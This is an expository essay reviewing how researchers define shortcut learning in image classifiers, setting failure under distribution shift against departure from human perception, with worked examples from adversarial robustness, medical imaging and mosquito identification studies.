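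The ground-truth distribution therefore explains what is wrong with the signature but does not determine whether the water is a shortcut. That depends on what is relevant, which people choose just as they choose the intended shift. For Steinmann and colleagues, a distribution shift is one way to discover a shortcut, while under the failure definition, a rule is a shortcut because it fails under the shift. Ye, Zheng and colleagues come closer to the failure definition in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024). They call certain features spurious because the features' correlations with the labels tend to change when real-world data shift.

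Some features are shortcuts under one definition but not the other. If the faint pattern in the cat and dog pictures survives the intended shift, it is not a shortcut under the failure definition, but a user who considers only visible anatomy relevant can still call it one. Conversely, suppose a program that recognises a bird by its plumage fails in mist, where a program that uses the silhouette succeeds. Steinmann and colleagues would not count this as a shortcut because the plumage is relevant, but it is one under the failure definition when the shift is to misty conditions.

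A developer needs labelled data from the changed conditions to apply the failure definition. The relevance definition instead requires someone to know what a feature is and judge whether it belongs to the task, which is hard for a pattern that nobody can see.

### Two cues and a mix of hospitals

Suppose a program can detect a disease on a scan using either of two cues. The visible cue, a shadow that any radiologist would recognise, is right in 90% of cases at every hospital. The invisible cue is right in 95% of cases at most hospitals but in only 50% at hospitals with an older scanner.

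If *q* is the share of all cases that come from older scanners, the invisible cue has an overall accuracy of

0.95(1 − *q*) + 0.50*q* = 0.95 − 0.45*q*.

This is above 0.90 only if *q* is below 0.05/0.45, or one ninth. The invisible cue therefore performs better overall when fewer than about 11% of cases come from older scanners.

If 5% of 2,000 patients are at hospitals with older scanners, the invisible cue gives 50 wrong answers among those 100 patients and 95 among the 1,900 at hospitals with newer scanners, or 145 in total. The visible cue gives 10 and 190, or 200 in total. A health ministry that compares total errors would choose the invisible cue, although it produces five times as many errors as the visible cue at the hospitals with older scanners.

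These proportions don't matter under the definition. If the intended shift includes a single hospital with an older scanner, the invisible cue is a shortcut, even if it would save lives on balance. A shortcut in this sense fails somewhere, but it isn't necessarily worse overall. If a developer restricted the program to hospitals with newer scanners, the rule would no longer be a shortcut, though none of its weights had changed.

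To draw that line, the developer has to find out where the cue works, which is easy in this example. Among 20 patients with confirmed diagnoses, the cue should be right about 19 times with a newer scanner and about 10 times with an older one. If the developer accepts hospitals where it is right at least 15 times, a hospital with an older scanner will pass only about 2% of the time. Real differences between hospitals are usually smaller and would take more cases to detect.

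### Which changes belong in the set

No useful rule stays accurate under every change in the data. If a rule makes a mistake, a distribution could contain only cases like that one, and there the rule would score zero while some other rule scored 100%. Every imperfect rule would therefore be a shortcut if the intended shift included every possible distribution, and no rule would be one if it included only the training distribution. Ye and colleagues refer to the "no free lunch" theorem of machine learning, according to which no single model is best for all problems, so every method has to rest on assumptions about the data it will be used on.

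Researchers have built test sets from models' mistakes. ImageNet-A, one of the tests on changed data that Geirhos and colleagues recommend, consists of natural photographs that several leading models consistently got wrong. This makes it useful for finding weaknesses, but those models score low on it because the photographs were selected that way, so their scores don't measure how often they would fail in ordinary use.

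Whether the set should include an attacker depends on the application. Geirhos and colleagues describe an adversarial attack as a test on worst-case data for one model, and they take a successful attack as a sign that something like shortcut learning may be occurring. If the intended shift includes attacks, no further experiment is needed to show that a rule that depends on non-robust features can fail, because an allowed perturbation can by definition reverse these features. Such attacks are to be expected when a program screens uploaded pictures for forbidden content. A new stain or microscope is a greater risk for a program that reads tissue slides inside a laboratory, and experiments are needed to find out whether its non-robust features remain predictive after such a change.

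Leaving out the attacker does not make the worst case irrelevant, though. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) show why in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose a program errs on 1% of the copies of a picture that one makes by adding normally distributed random noise, with standard deviation *σ*, to every pixel value. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the geometry of the normal distribution, then guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within

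−*σ*Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ 2.33*σ*

of a copy that the program gets wrong, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The noise itself moves a CIFAR-10 picture, with its 3,072 values, by about √3,072 · *σ* ≈ 55*σ*. The nearest error is thus more than 20 times closer to the noisy copy than the original is. If *σ* is a tenth of the brightness range, 2.33*σ* amounts to about one step out of 255 for each value.

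A hospital's program can resist tiny perturbations of noisy scans only if it also classifies scans with random noise almost perfectly. The same is true of every classifier, whatever features it uses, though this applies to noisy copies of images rather than the clean originals. If a small adversarial perturbation fools a program on a noisy image, that is therefore weak evidence that the program relies on a special kind of feature.

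### Patterns that help in one test and hurt in another

Even without an attacker, the same kind of pattern can pass one test on changed data and fail another. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, looked for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a model to recognise a class. Their search divides the images' frequencies into large blocks, tries random combinations, and keeps those that give the model the smallest error. It then repeats this with smaller blocks until about 5% of the frequencies remain. If the model still recognises more than a chosen share of a class's pictures from these frequencies alone, the researchers say the class has a frequency shortcut. Most of these patterns correspond to textures, but they are hard to find by looking at the pictures.

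The models recognised classes with frequency shortcuts better than other classes in newly collected photographs and in photographs with artificial noise, blur and bad weather. They recognised the same classes worse than the others in cartoons, paintings and toys, while sketches showed little difference. Wang and colleagues attribute this to texture, which the corruptions largely preserve and the artworks do not. Whether a texture rule is a shortcut may therefore depend on whether the model is used on photographs or artworks.

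The comparison has two weaknesses. Classes with a distinctive texture may be easier to recognise in photographs, whatever the model relies on. The measure also ignores false positives. One network recognised 66% of ordinary pictures of window screens and 94% of the filtered ones, but it would also score highly on the filtered ones if it labelled every picture with that filter a window screen.

Comparing two models gives evidence about the rules they learned rather than about individual features. A compact transformer and a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, were about equally accurate on ImageNet, at 80.6% and 80.1%. The transformer had the strongest tendency of the models tested to learn frequency shortcuts, yet it scored 57.7% on the corrupted photographs, against 48.9% for ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues suggest that the frequency patterns do no harm there as long as they do not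 stop the model from learning other features. The two networks also differ in design, so the patterns may not be the reason for the transformer's lead.

### Non-robust features in medical images

In April 2026, Mouton and colleagues tested how non-robust features perform when the data change. They used five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images for research. On each dataset they trained one network normally, so that it could use any feature, and another adversarially, so that it relied mainly on robust features. They tested both networks on ordinary images and on copies with artificial changes such as noise, blur, altered contrast and file compression. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

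On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, the normally trained network scored 88.55% on ordinary images and 24.89% on corrupted copies, while the adversarially trained one scored 76.08% and 45.78%. On OctMNIST, a collection of retinal scans, the normally trained network scored 82.90% on ordinary images and 27.72% on corrupted ones, while the adversarially trained one scored 72.60% and 60.90%. Over the five collections, Mouton and colleagues estimate that non-robust features raise scores by 2 to 12 percentage points on ordinary images and lower them by 8 to 33 points on most of the corrupted sets. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of chest X-rays, where adversarial training did not give the best score on corrupted images.

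The calculation for the two hospital cues also applies here. On PathMNIST, the normally trained network scores 12.47 points higher than the other network on ordinary images and 20.89 points lower on corrupted ones, so it does better overall if fewer than about 37% of the images are corrupted. On OctMNIST the limit is about 24%. Few laboratories would have that many corrupted images, but an average doesn't show how a network would perform at a clinic whose images are all corrupted. For PathMNIST, neither network would be fit for use there.

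Mouton and colleagues advise against using non-robust features in settings where users expect certain shifts in the data and put safety and interpretability first, but they would keep these features where the goal is accuracy on familiar data. They also point out that nobody knows which kind of model physicians would prefer.

It is unclear how far the results apply to a hospital. The corruptions are artificial, and the researchers did not test images from an independent source, such as another clinic's scanner. They shrank all the images to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes much of the detail a pathologist would use and much of the fine detail that might contain invisible features. They used only one network design and did not train the normal network on corrupted images, a common precaution that might have narrowed the gap.

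The networks trained on non-robust features alone scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and most of them did little better than guessing on corrupted images. But their training labels were random targets, so some robust features may have leaked into the training data. The comparison between normal and adversarial training does not depend on these networks, but it does assume that adversarial training differs from normal training mainly in the features it discourages. The results on fog and contrast below give some reason to doubt that assumption.

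### Do invisible features spoil some pictures?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues go further in *Natural Jammers* (October 2026), arguing that non-robust features sometimes mislead a model on ordinary photographs, even without an attack or a change in the data. They ran a normally trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Both were right on 33,071 and both were wrong on 9,787. Only the normal network was right on 5,002 (10.0%), and only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140 (4.3%). With other networks and moderate adversarial training, the share of images that only the adversarially trained network got right was mostly between 4% and 5%. They call these images jammed, because they think non-robust features drown out evidence that the normal network could otherwise use.

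Zhang and colleagues' main evidence comes from a filter that removes high frequencies. Without the filter, the normal network by definition gets none of the jammed pictures right. With it, the network got 31.8% of them right, but its accuracy on the pictures that both networks had recognised fell from 100% to 85.1%. A stronger filter reduced its accuracy on the pictures that only the normal network had recognised from 100% to 23.7%. They conclude that the normal network had relied on fine detail to recognise this last group, and that fine detail had caused its errors on the jammed pictures.

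However, the selection alone could produce this pattern, because accuracy can only rise in a group of pictures that starts at 0% and only fall in one that starts at 100%. Suppose that 64% of the jammed pictures are borderline cases, on which the network has a 50% chance of answering correctly after any small change to the picture. Then 32% of the jammed pictures would recover after any small change, even if no feature had been pushing the network toward a wrong answer.

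Borderline pictures are common. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) compared variants of a smaller network, ResNet-18, that differed in design or training. Every variant recognised the same 48.2% of the ImageNet validation images and missed the same 14.3%, so the outcome on the other 37.5% depended on the variant. Even the copies of a single network that D'Amour and colleagues trained disagreed on about 16% of ordinary test images. In *Natural Jammers*, exactly one of the two networks was right on 14.3% of images. The 16% includes cases where two copies gave different wrong answers, so it is not strictly comparable with the *Natural Jammers* figure. But a second normally trained network would probably be right on a few per cent of the pictures that the first one missed, and nobody would attribute that to robust features.

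Other results in *Natural Jammers* fit this explanation at least as well as the theory of jamming. When the researchers cropped 2% from the edges and enlarged the pictures to their original size, 738 of the 2,140 jammed pictures no longer counted as jammed, and 873 others newly did. We would expect such turnover if being in the jammed group were partly luck. Pictures also recovered when the researchers painted over a 2% border instead of cropping it. Painting the border leaves every pixel inside it unchanged, so the recovery cannot have come from disturbing fine detail in the middle of the picture.

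Zhang and colleagues instead take the turnover as a sign that a jammer works only when fine detail lines up precisely with the rest of the picture. To support this, they transplanted the high frequencies of jammed pictures into other pictures that the network had recognised. The network gave the new picture the jammed picture's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. This shows that the fine detail does not produce the wrong label by itself, unlike the perturbations in the permuted training set of Ilyas and colleagues, which taught new networks to recognise the target class. But the transplants would fail in the same way if there were no jammers and the original errors were near-misses.

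A control could separate the two explanations by applying the same filter to pictures that one normally trained network misses and another gets right. If about 32% of these also recover, the original recovery rate isn't evidence of anything specific to the adversarially trained network. The recovery rate for the 9,787 pictures that both networks missed would also help, although many of those may be hard for any model. Without such a comparison, we know that one network beat another on 4% to 5% of the pictures, but not how many of those errors non-robust features caused.

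Even if these features interfere with classifying some pictures, that would not make them shortcuts, since a cue that is right 95% of the time still misleads the other 5%. On ImageNet, the normal network was right where the adversarially trained one was wrong more than twice as often as the reverse, so the extra features it learned helped on balance.

### Fog, contrast and backgrounds

Adversarial training does not help against every kind of change in the data, which suggests that non-robust features are not the main reason models fail when the data change. Ford and colleagues tested a normally trained and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial corruptions, each at five levels of severity.

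| Corruption | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Shot noise, average | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur, average | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| Contrast, average | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| Contrast, severest level | 85.7% | 55.3% |
| Fog, average | 90.4% | 72.7% |
| Fog, severest level | 76.6% | 44.2% |

Adversarial training made models much more accurate on images with noise and some kinds of blur, but much less accurate on images with fog or low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3%, a result that has also been wrongly reported as the one for fog. In the most severe fog, the drop was slightly larger, from 76.6% to 44.2%.

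Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to frequency. Relative to what natural pictures contain, noise mostly changes the fine detail (high frequencies). Fog and low contrast mostly change the broad variations in brightness (low frequencies). Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to high frequencies and more dependent on low ones, so it protects against noise but leaves the network vulnerable to fog. In a direct test, they added noise of a fixed strength at different frequencies. When they confined it to the lowest frequencies, the normally trained network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. At high frequencies, the adversarially trained network did far better.

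A simpler change had the opposite effect on ImageNet. When Yin and colleagues filtered only the lowest frequencies out of a network's input images, its accuracy in fog rose from 57.2% to 64.6%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell by just over one point. In fog, relying on broad brightness patterns that anyone can see had hurt the network's accuracy. If a shortcut is defined by failure in fog, a rule that relies on those patterns is a better candidate than one that uses fine detail.

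However, the frequency account does not explain every result. Training a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog reduced its accuracy in the most severe fog from 74.3% to 46.3%, although under this account the training should have helped.

Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how the results are averaged. Yin and colleagues found that it raised mean accuracy over all corruptions from 77% to 81%. Another common score divides the error on each corruption by the error of the normally trained network and then takes the mean. By that score, adversarial training made the network 8% worse, because it raised some low error rates by a large factor. On brightened pictures, for example, the error rate rose from 5% to 13%. Someone who chooses an intended shift therefore has to decide how much each condition counts as well as which conditions to include.

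The corruptions in the medical images included noise, blur and compression, against which adversarial training does well, so a test with more fog-like changes might have shown a smaller advantage or none. Developers are also not limited to the two networks. A training method called AutoAugment applies a varied mixture of changes to the training pictures, without singling out features that people cannot see. It reached a mean accuracy of 86% on the corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and about 95% in fog and at low contrast. It beat normal training on all but one corruption, even though Yin and colleagues had removed changes of brightness and contrast from the mixture.

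Discouraging non-robust features can also make a model depend more on visible shortcuts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, compared 20 adversarially trained networks with normally trained ones on pictures with swapped backgrounds. When the new background came from a random class instead of the object's own class, a normally trained ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while one trained against strong attacks lost 18.9%.

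A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a linear model has to predict a quantity from two features, the animal's shape and the background, and both equal that quantity in the training data. The model makes the same predictions on these data whether it puts all its weight on the shape, (1, 0), or divides it equally, (½, ½). If an attacker can perturb the features by a straight-line (Euclidean) distance of at most *ε*, the attack can move the prediction by up to *ε* times the length of the weight vector, which is *ε* for the first set of weights and about 0.71*ε* for the second. Training against such attacks therefore favours the model that also uses the background.

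If the limit applies to each feature separately, the attacker can change both features by the full *ε*. The prediction then moves by *ε* times the sum of the weights, which is 1 in both cases, so the advantage disappears. The advantage returns if the background varies on a larger scale than the shape, because the same perturbation then disturbs the background less. The experiments roughly agree. Nine of the ten networks trained against attacks with a limit on the total change depended more on backgrounds than the normally trained networks did, compared with five of the ten trained against attacks with a limit on each pixel.

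Moayeri and colleagues found the same tendency in unedited photographs. On artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures, where the corruption affects both the object and the background, the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks fell roughly in proportion to their lower accuracy on clean pictures. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings and positions, it fell by more than that. A developer who uses adversarial training to remove features that humans cannot perceive may therefore end up with a model that relies more on backgrounds, such as the grass behind a cow.

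## Defining a shortcut by departure from human perception

A developer who removes features that people cannot perceive, even though the model then relies more on backgrounds, presumably considers imperceptible features wrong in themselves. On this view, a model should recognise a cat by what people see in a cat, even if some other rule would never fail. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) comes close to this position. It treats networks' failure to distinguish robust from non-robust features as shortcut learning, and contrasts networks with people, who rely heavily on shape, edges and the boundaries of objects. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. One interpretation it lists counts every adversarially brittle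 feature as a shortcut, whether or not an attack is likely.

### What researchers object to in a correlation

Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it is not causal. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon, but changing the tides would not change the brightness. One could still use the brightness to predict the tides, as Bell and Wang (2026) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*.

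Bell and Wang studied what machine learning researchers mean by "spurious". They searched a publication database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", developed a set of codes from 65 relevant papers, and applied the codes to 222 more. Only 12 of the 287 papers (4%) relied on causality to justify the term. The other justifications fell into four "frames", and a paper could use more than one.

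The most common frame was generalizability (126 papers, 44%), under which a model should use only correlations that also hold in unseen data. Under relevance (104 papers, 36%), a model should use only correlations related to the task. A hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand, for example, has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, though *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) adds that deciding such cases ultimately takes domain expertise. Under harmfulness (80 papers, 28%), a model should avoid correlations that cause social or ethical harm, such as worse results for a minority. Under human-likeness (53 papers, 18%), it should use only correlations that a person would use for the same task.

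These percentages measure how researchers argue and are not evidence of who is right. The search would have missed papers that discuss the same patterns only under another name, such as "non-robust features".

All four objections apply to a model that predicts pneumonia from a metal token. The only clear objection to using the faint texture in the cat and dog pictures may be that no human would use it.

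Bell and Wang are sceptical of that objection. They argue that demanding human-like vision requires a complete and universal account of human vision, which nobody has. Psychologists have drawn most of their participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and important findings about visual perception changed substantially when researchers repeated the experiments elsewhere. Some perceptual habits may well be universal, but it is hard to know which.

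Some researchers also want a model to reach its answers the way people do. No program can meet this demand literally, because brains use neurons and programs run on digital machines. A milder version would require the model to use the same cognitive building blocks as people, but unless one knows what these are, one could describe almost any function as human-like or as spurious. Bell and Wang also doubt that imitation is always desirable, since developers often want systems that beat people at medical diagnosis or avoid the biases in human decisions.

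The first two criticisms have more force against a broad version of the perceptual definition than against a narrow one. Saying which features people *would use* for a task requires a good theory of human vision, but measuring contrast thresholds is enough to show that people *cannot see* a brightness change of one step in 256. The doubt about whether imitation is desirable applies to both versions.

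### The argument from who fixes the label

The best argument for the perceptual definition is that annotators label photographs by what they see, so a pattern they cannot see plays no part in the label. If someone replaced the imperceptible texture in a cat picture with the texture typical of dog pictures, annotators would still write "cat". The texture may therefore accompany the category without being part of what makes a picture belong to it.

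In their study of high-frequency image content, Wang, Wu and colleagues put the first steps into symbols. They split a picture *x* into a part *x*ₗ that people perceive and a part *x*ₕ that they do not. If *H* is the human labeller, the label is

*y* = *H*(*x*) = *H*(*x*ₗ).

But the network trains on both parts and may use *x*ₕ to reduce its errors. Wang, Wu and colleagues distinguish this from memorising individual pictures, because *x*ₕ can contain information that also holds in new data.

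This account explains why anyone who looks at the permuted training set of Ilyas and colleagues considers it mislabelled. Some pictures labelled "deer" contain features of deer that humans cannot perceive, but humans decide what counts as a deer, and they see cats in these pictures.

Concluding that the faint texture is a shortcut because it merely accompanies the label is a weaker step. A rash accompanies measles without being the infection, and doctors rightly use it for diagnosis. To exclude the texture, one has to add that a model should use only the features that determined the label. The obvious reason is that a feature that merely accompanies the label, unlike one that determined it, can stop predicting it. But that is a prediction about what happens when the data change, so the argument depends on the failure definition. Someone who rejects the texture even when it never fails needs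 another reason.

A formal version of the perceptual view has the same dependence. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Human-aligned Cross-domain Robust Models by Countering Misaligned Features*, assume two labelling functions. The human-aligned function gives the correct label for every possible input. The misaligned function uses other features and agrees with the first on all the training data, but not necessarily elsewhere. In their illustration, a model has to tell triangles from circles, and in the training data colour happens to coincide with shape. They prove that, with high probability,

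error on new data ≤ error on training data + *c* + a term for the limited sample.

Here *c* is the share of training examples that the model gets right but would get wrong after some change to the misaligned features alone. Suppose a model errs on 2% of the training examples and *c* is 30%. The theorem guarantees only that its error on new data stays below 32% plus the last term. If *c* were zero, the bound would be 2% plus that term.

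The theorem assumes that human features are safe, so it cannot show that they are. It defines the new data as data that people consider similar to the old, and it assumes that the human-aligned function labels them correctly. Wang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that whether shape or colour counts as aligned is subjective and depends on the task. Calculating *c* also requires knowing which features are misaligned, which is hard if people cannot perceive them.

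### Labels that do not come from looking

The argument's first premise fails when the label comes from a source other than human perception. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) ends with a conversation between two fictional graduate students, Eric and Irma. Eric says that most image classification imitates a human process that goes from pixels to a label. Irma replies that the input may be an X-ray and the label the result of a biopsy on the same patient.

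In Irma's example, the tumour causes both the laboratory result and the marks on the X-ray. Neither a shadow that every radiologist can see nor a texture that none can see determined the label. If the tumour causes both marks, they are the same kind of evidence, and the shadow's visibility is no reason to treat it as more a part of the category than the texture.

That doesn't make the texture legitimate signal, since it might come from the scanner. Irma expects more problems in this case, because when the image is an effect of the thing to be predicted, the relation between image and label may change from one setting to another. With an independent ground truth, the argument against invisible features no longer holds, but a developer still has good reason to test them on changed data.

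### Departure as a warning sign

In a more modest version of the perceptual view, departure from human perception is evidence of a shortcut but doesn't define one. People recognise cats in fog, at dusk and in children's drawings, so the features they use have already worked under many conditions. A model that relies on other features is using something less widely tested.

The best support comes from *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023), which compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human judgements of how similar pictures are. Models that agreed more with people did better on ImageNet-A, artworks and sketches than expected from their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

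When the models had to learn new classes from a few examples, however, those with the highest and the lowest agreement both did better than those in the middle. Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this from a model in which a teacher answers questions such as "Is this closer to A than to B?" If the student's own view differs from the teacher's with probability *ε*, each answer conveys

1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*)

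bits of information. This is about 0.53 bits at *ε* = 0.1 and zero at *ε* = 0.5. At *ε* = 0.9 it is 0.53 again, because a student who nearly always disagrees can reverse the answers. They conclude that agreement with people is often sufficient for good generalisation but not necessary.

The results on artworks and sketches may also make human-like models look better than they are. People draw sketches for other people to recognise, so a sketch keeps the features that people look for. Images from a new microscope don't favour those features in this way. The 491 models also differed in design, but Sucholutsky and Griffiths corrected only for accuracy on ordinary pictures.

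In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training and measured several ways in which they depart from human perception. One measure was shape bias, the tendency to classify a picture by shape rather than texture. When a picture has the shape of a bear and the texture of clocks, people nearly always go by the shape, and their average shape bias is 0.96 out of 1. Among the networks, a stronger shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and none of the measures predicted performance across all kinds of test.

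The results for high frequencies fit the warning-sign argument least well. Networks that could recognise some pictures from high frequencies alone tended to do better on ordinary, corrupted and artistic pictures, and worse only under attack. The benefit levelled off or reversed beyond a certain point, and even the network that relied most on high frequencies recognised only 9% of pictures from them alone. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that frequency shortcuts in the test sets could be responsible, though they doubt that so many different test sets contain the same ones. Their evidence is a correlation across networks, so it doesn't show that the high frequencies caused the better scores.

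All current models depart from human perception to some extent. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that on distorted pictures, no model agrees with people nearly as much as people agree with one another. Knowing that a model departs from human perception therefore cannot help a developer choose between models, although knowing how far it departs might.

Making a model adversarially robust does not give it human categories either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks in the study matched a person's choice about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched it at least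 85% of the time.

The first of those figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The two networks gave opposite answers to a question with two options, so exactly one of them agreed with the participant each time, and their average agreement had to be about 50%. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This is better evidence of a real gap, though the gap would probably be smaller on pictures that were not designed to cause disagreement.

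Human categories have a mixed record too. Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a 16th-century alchemist and a modern chemist, who know the same materials but would struggle to learn from each other's experiments. Both are human, and chemistry advanced by departing from the alchemist's categories. A feature's departure from human judgement is therefore a good reason to test it on changed data before deciding whether to discard it.

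### Whose perception, and how good is it?

Anyone who defines shortcuts by human perception has to decide whose perception counts. Reznik and colleagues admitted only participants aged 18 to 50 who lived in the United States, spoke English as a first language and had no colour-vision deficiency. Such restrictions are sensible in an experiment but a poor basis for a definition. A difference between red and green would be a legitimate feature by most viewers' standards but a shortcut by a colour-blind viewer's. Similarly, a radiologist sees things on a scan that a layperson misses.

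The standard looks even more arbitrary when human vision is compared with that of other species. *Light matters* cites work by Eaton on 139 songbird species whose males and females look alike to people. When Eaton took the birds' colour vision into account, the sexes differed in 92.8% of the species. Such figures depend heavily on how large a colour difference must be before a bird is assumed to notice it. Among the Amazonian species that *Light matters* examines, the share fell from 81.8% to about 27% at a stricter threshold. Still, a program that sorted songbirds by these colours would be using a shortcut by human standards, even though the birds would consider the feature ordinary.

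People also take shortcuts. Someone who assumes a distant brown shape is a cow because it is in a pasture uses the same cue as the classifier that fails to recognize cows on a beach. Bell and Wang recall an Amazon recruiting tool that marked down women's applications because it had learned from résumés that came mostly from men. Recruiters can perceive an applicant's gender, and some have let it influence them, so the tool's similarity to human judgment would not justify it.

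People cannot do some tasks by eye at all. Three mosquito species of the *Anopheles gambiae* complex look the same to entomologists, but health workers need to know which are present in order to control malaria. *Deep learning and wing interferential patterns identify Anopheles species* describes a network that distinguished them from patterns on their wings with 100%, 100% and 88% accuracy, though its accuracy was only about 50% for seven of the 20 species in the study. In *Delimiting cryptic morphological variation among human malaria vector species*, Couret, Moreira and colleagues (2020) applied networks to ordinary photographs of whole mosquitoes. If people cannot tell two species apart by looking, the correct labels have to come from a source other than visual inspection. Any image feature that separates the species is then one that people have missed, so under the perceptual definition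 every successful program for this task would use a shortcut.

### Where the two definitions disagree

Compression history is an invisible feature that does fail when used to detect AI-generated pictures. In many training collections, it differs between natural photographs and generated pictures. Grommelt and colleagues (2024) found in *Fake or JPEG?* that detectors had partly learned to detect compression. The detectors mistook more generated pictures for natural ones after the pictures were compressed. Compression might have destroyed the traces of the generator, but that wouldn't explain why the detectors also became better at recognising natural photographs, which contain no such traces, after those were compressed.

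*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examines a collection in which all the real images share one set of compression settings and all the generated images share another. A program could tell the two groups apart from the file header, without reading any pixels.

The table combines the two criteria, with one example for each combination.

| | Survives the intended shift | Fails under the intended shift |
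|---|---|---|
| People perceive it | A cow's outline, when cows appear in new surroundings | The grass behind a cow, when cows also appear on beaches |
| People do not perceive it | Differences between look-alike mosquitoes, provided they persist in other regions and with other cameras | Compression traces, when people also compress generated pictures |

The two definitions agree that a rule based on compression traces is a shortcut and that a rule based on the outline is not. They disagree about the mosquito rule, which would be a shortcut only under the perceptual definition. This assumes that the network did not learn something about how a laboratory kept or photographed its insects, which it might have. The evidence is firmer for the invisible features in CIFAR-10 pictures, which still predicted labels in CIFAR-10.1, although the change between the two datasets was mild.

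Whether the grass counts as a shortcut under the perceptual definition depends on the wording. If a shortcut has to rely on something people do not perceive, the definition excludes the grass, the best-known example in the field. If a shortcut only has to rely on a feature people would not use for the task, the grass counts, but then someone has to establish what people would use, which is the difficulty Bell and Wang raise. A bird's plumage, which people both see and use, is a shortcut only under the failure definition, and only if the intended shift is to misty conditions.

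Some correlations pass both tests and are still unacceptable. Online abuse often targets minorities, so a post that mentions a minority is more likely to be abusive. Bell and Wang point out that this correlation is real and stable, and anyone can see the words it depends on. But a filter that uses it will remove innocent posts by and about the people it should protect.

### Different purposes

The failure definition suits prediction better. A malaria survey needs a model that identifies mosquito species correctly in the next district, whether or not an entomologist could have seen the cue it uses. The perceptual definition is useful here mainly as a stopgap, when a developer has no labelled data from the changed conditions and must decide which features to investigate first.

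Scientists who use networks as models of human vision need the broad version of the perceptual definition. A network that recognises cats from a texture people cannot see is a bad model of how people recognise them, even if it never makes a mistake. A good model of human vision should also fail on the pictures that people get wrong, though this would be an odd requirement for a medical device.

A different argument for the perceptual definition rests on accountability. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* proposes a "human perceptibility principle", under which networks should learn from features people can perceive if people are to understand the explanations. The researchers tested this on a detector of computer-generated faces. An ordinary network was right 99.97% of the time, but the heatmaps meant to explain its decisions often covered almost the whole picture, because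 the fine-grained traces it used were everywhere. When the researchers filtered out the fine detail, its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. A network trained on filtered pictures reached 98.57%, and its heatmaps highlighted features such as odd teeth and mismatched earrings.

Of 84 people who compared the two sets of heatmaps, 69 found the second network's closer to their own idea of why a face was fake. This shows that the explanations matched people's expectations, but not that they helped anyone catch more fakes. About 73% of the participants felt they had become better at spotting fakes, but the researchers asked only for their impression. The closer match to people's expectations came with lower accuracy, as the second network made 143 errors in 10,000 pictures and the first made 3.

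Whether a face is fake depends on where the file came from, not how it looks, so the argument based on who decides the label does not support the filter. The case for the filter is that people are owed reasons they can check when a program rejects their photograph. A platform might reasonably accept 140 extra errors in 10,000 to provide those reasons. The researchers add that their principle works only if the task has visible features to fall back on, and the task of telling look-alike mosquitoes apart may have none.

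## Whether the features are really invisible to people

To apply the perceptual definition, one has to decide which features people can see, but eyesight has no sharp cut-off for very faint patterns. In a forced-choice test, a person must say which of two patches contains a pattern, even if both look blank. As the contrast rises, the share of right answers climbs gradually from 50% to 100%, and researchers often take the contrast at which it reaches 75% as the threshold. Just below that threshold, people are still right more often than chance, so an experimenter who tests enough of them can measure the effect of patterns that none of them would report seeing.

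### Perturbed pictures at a glance

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether perturbations that fool many networks also affect people. The researchers computed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and gave each network an extra layer that blurred the edges of the picture roughly as the eye does. They showed 38 people each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise. The participants then chose between two classes, which were cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

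People could notice the perturbations on the screen, since they changed pixels by 32 steps out of 255, four times the limit that researchers usually set. But someone with time to look would still see a cat as a cat. The short display made people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so that a small effect could be detected.

In one condition, neither answer was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane with a slightly larger perturbation towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation had only degraded the image, participants would have chosen the target class half the time. They chose it significantly more often than that for all three pairs of classes.

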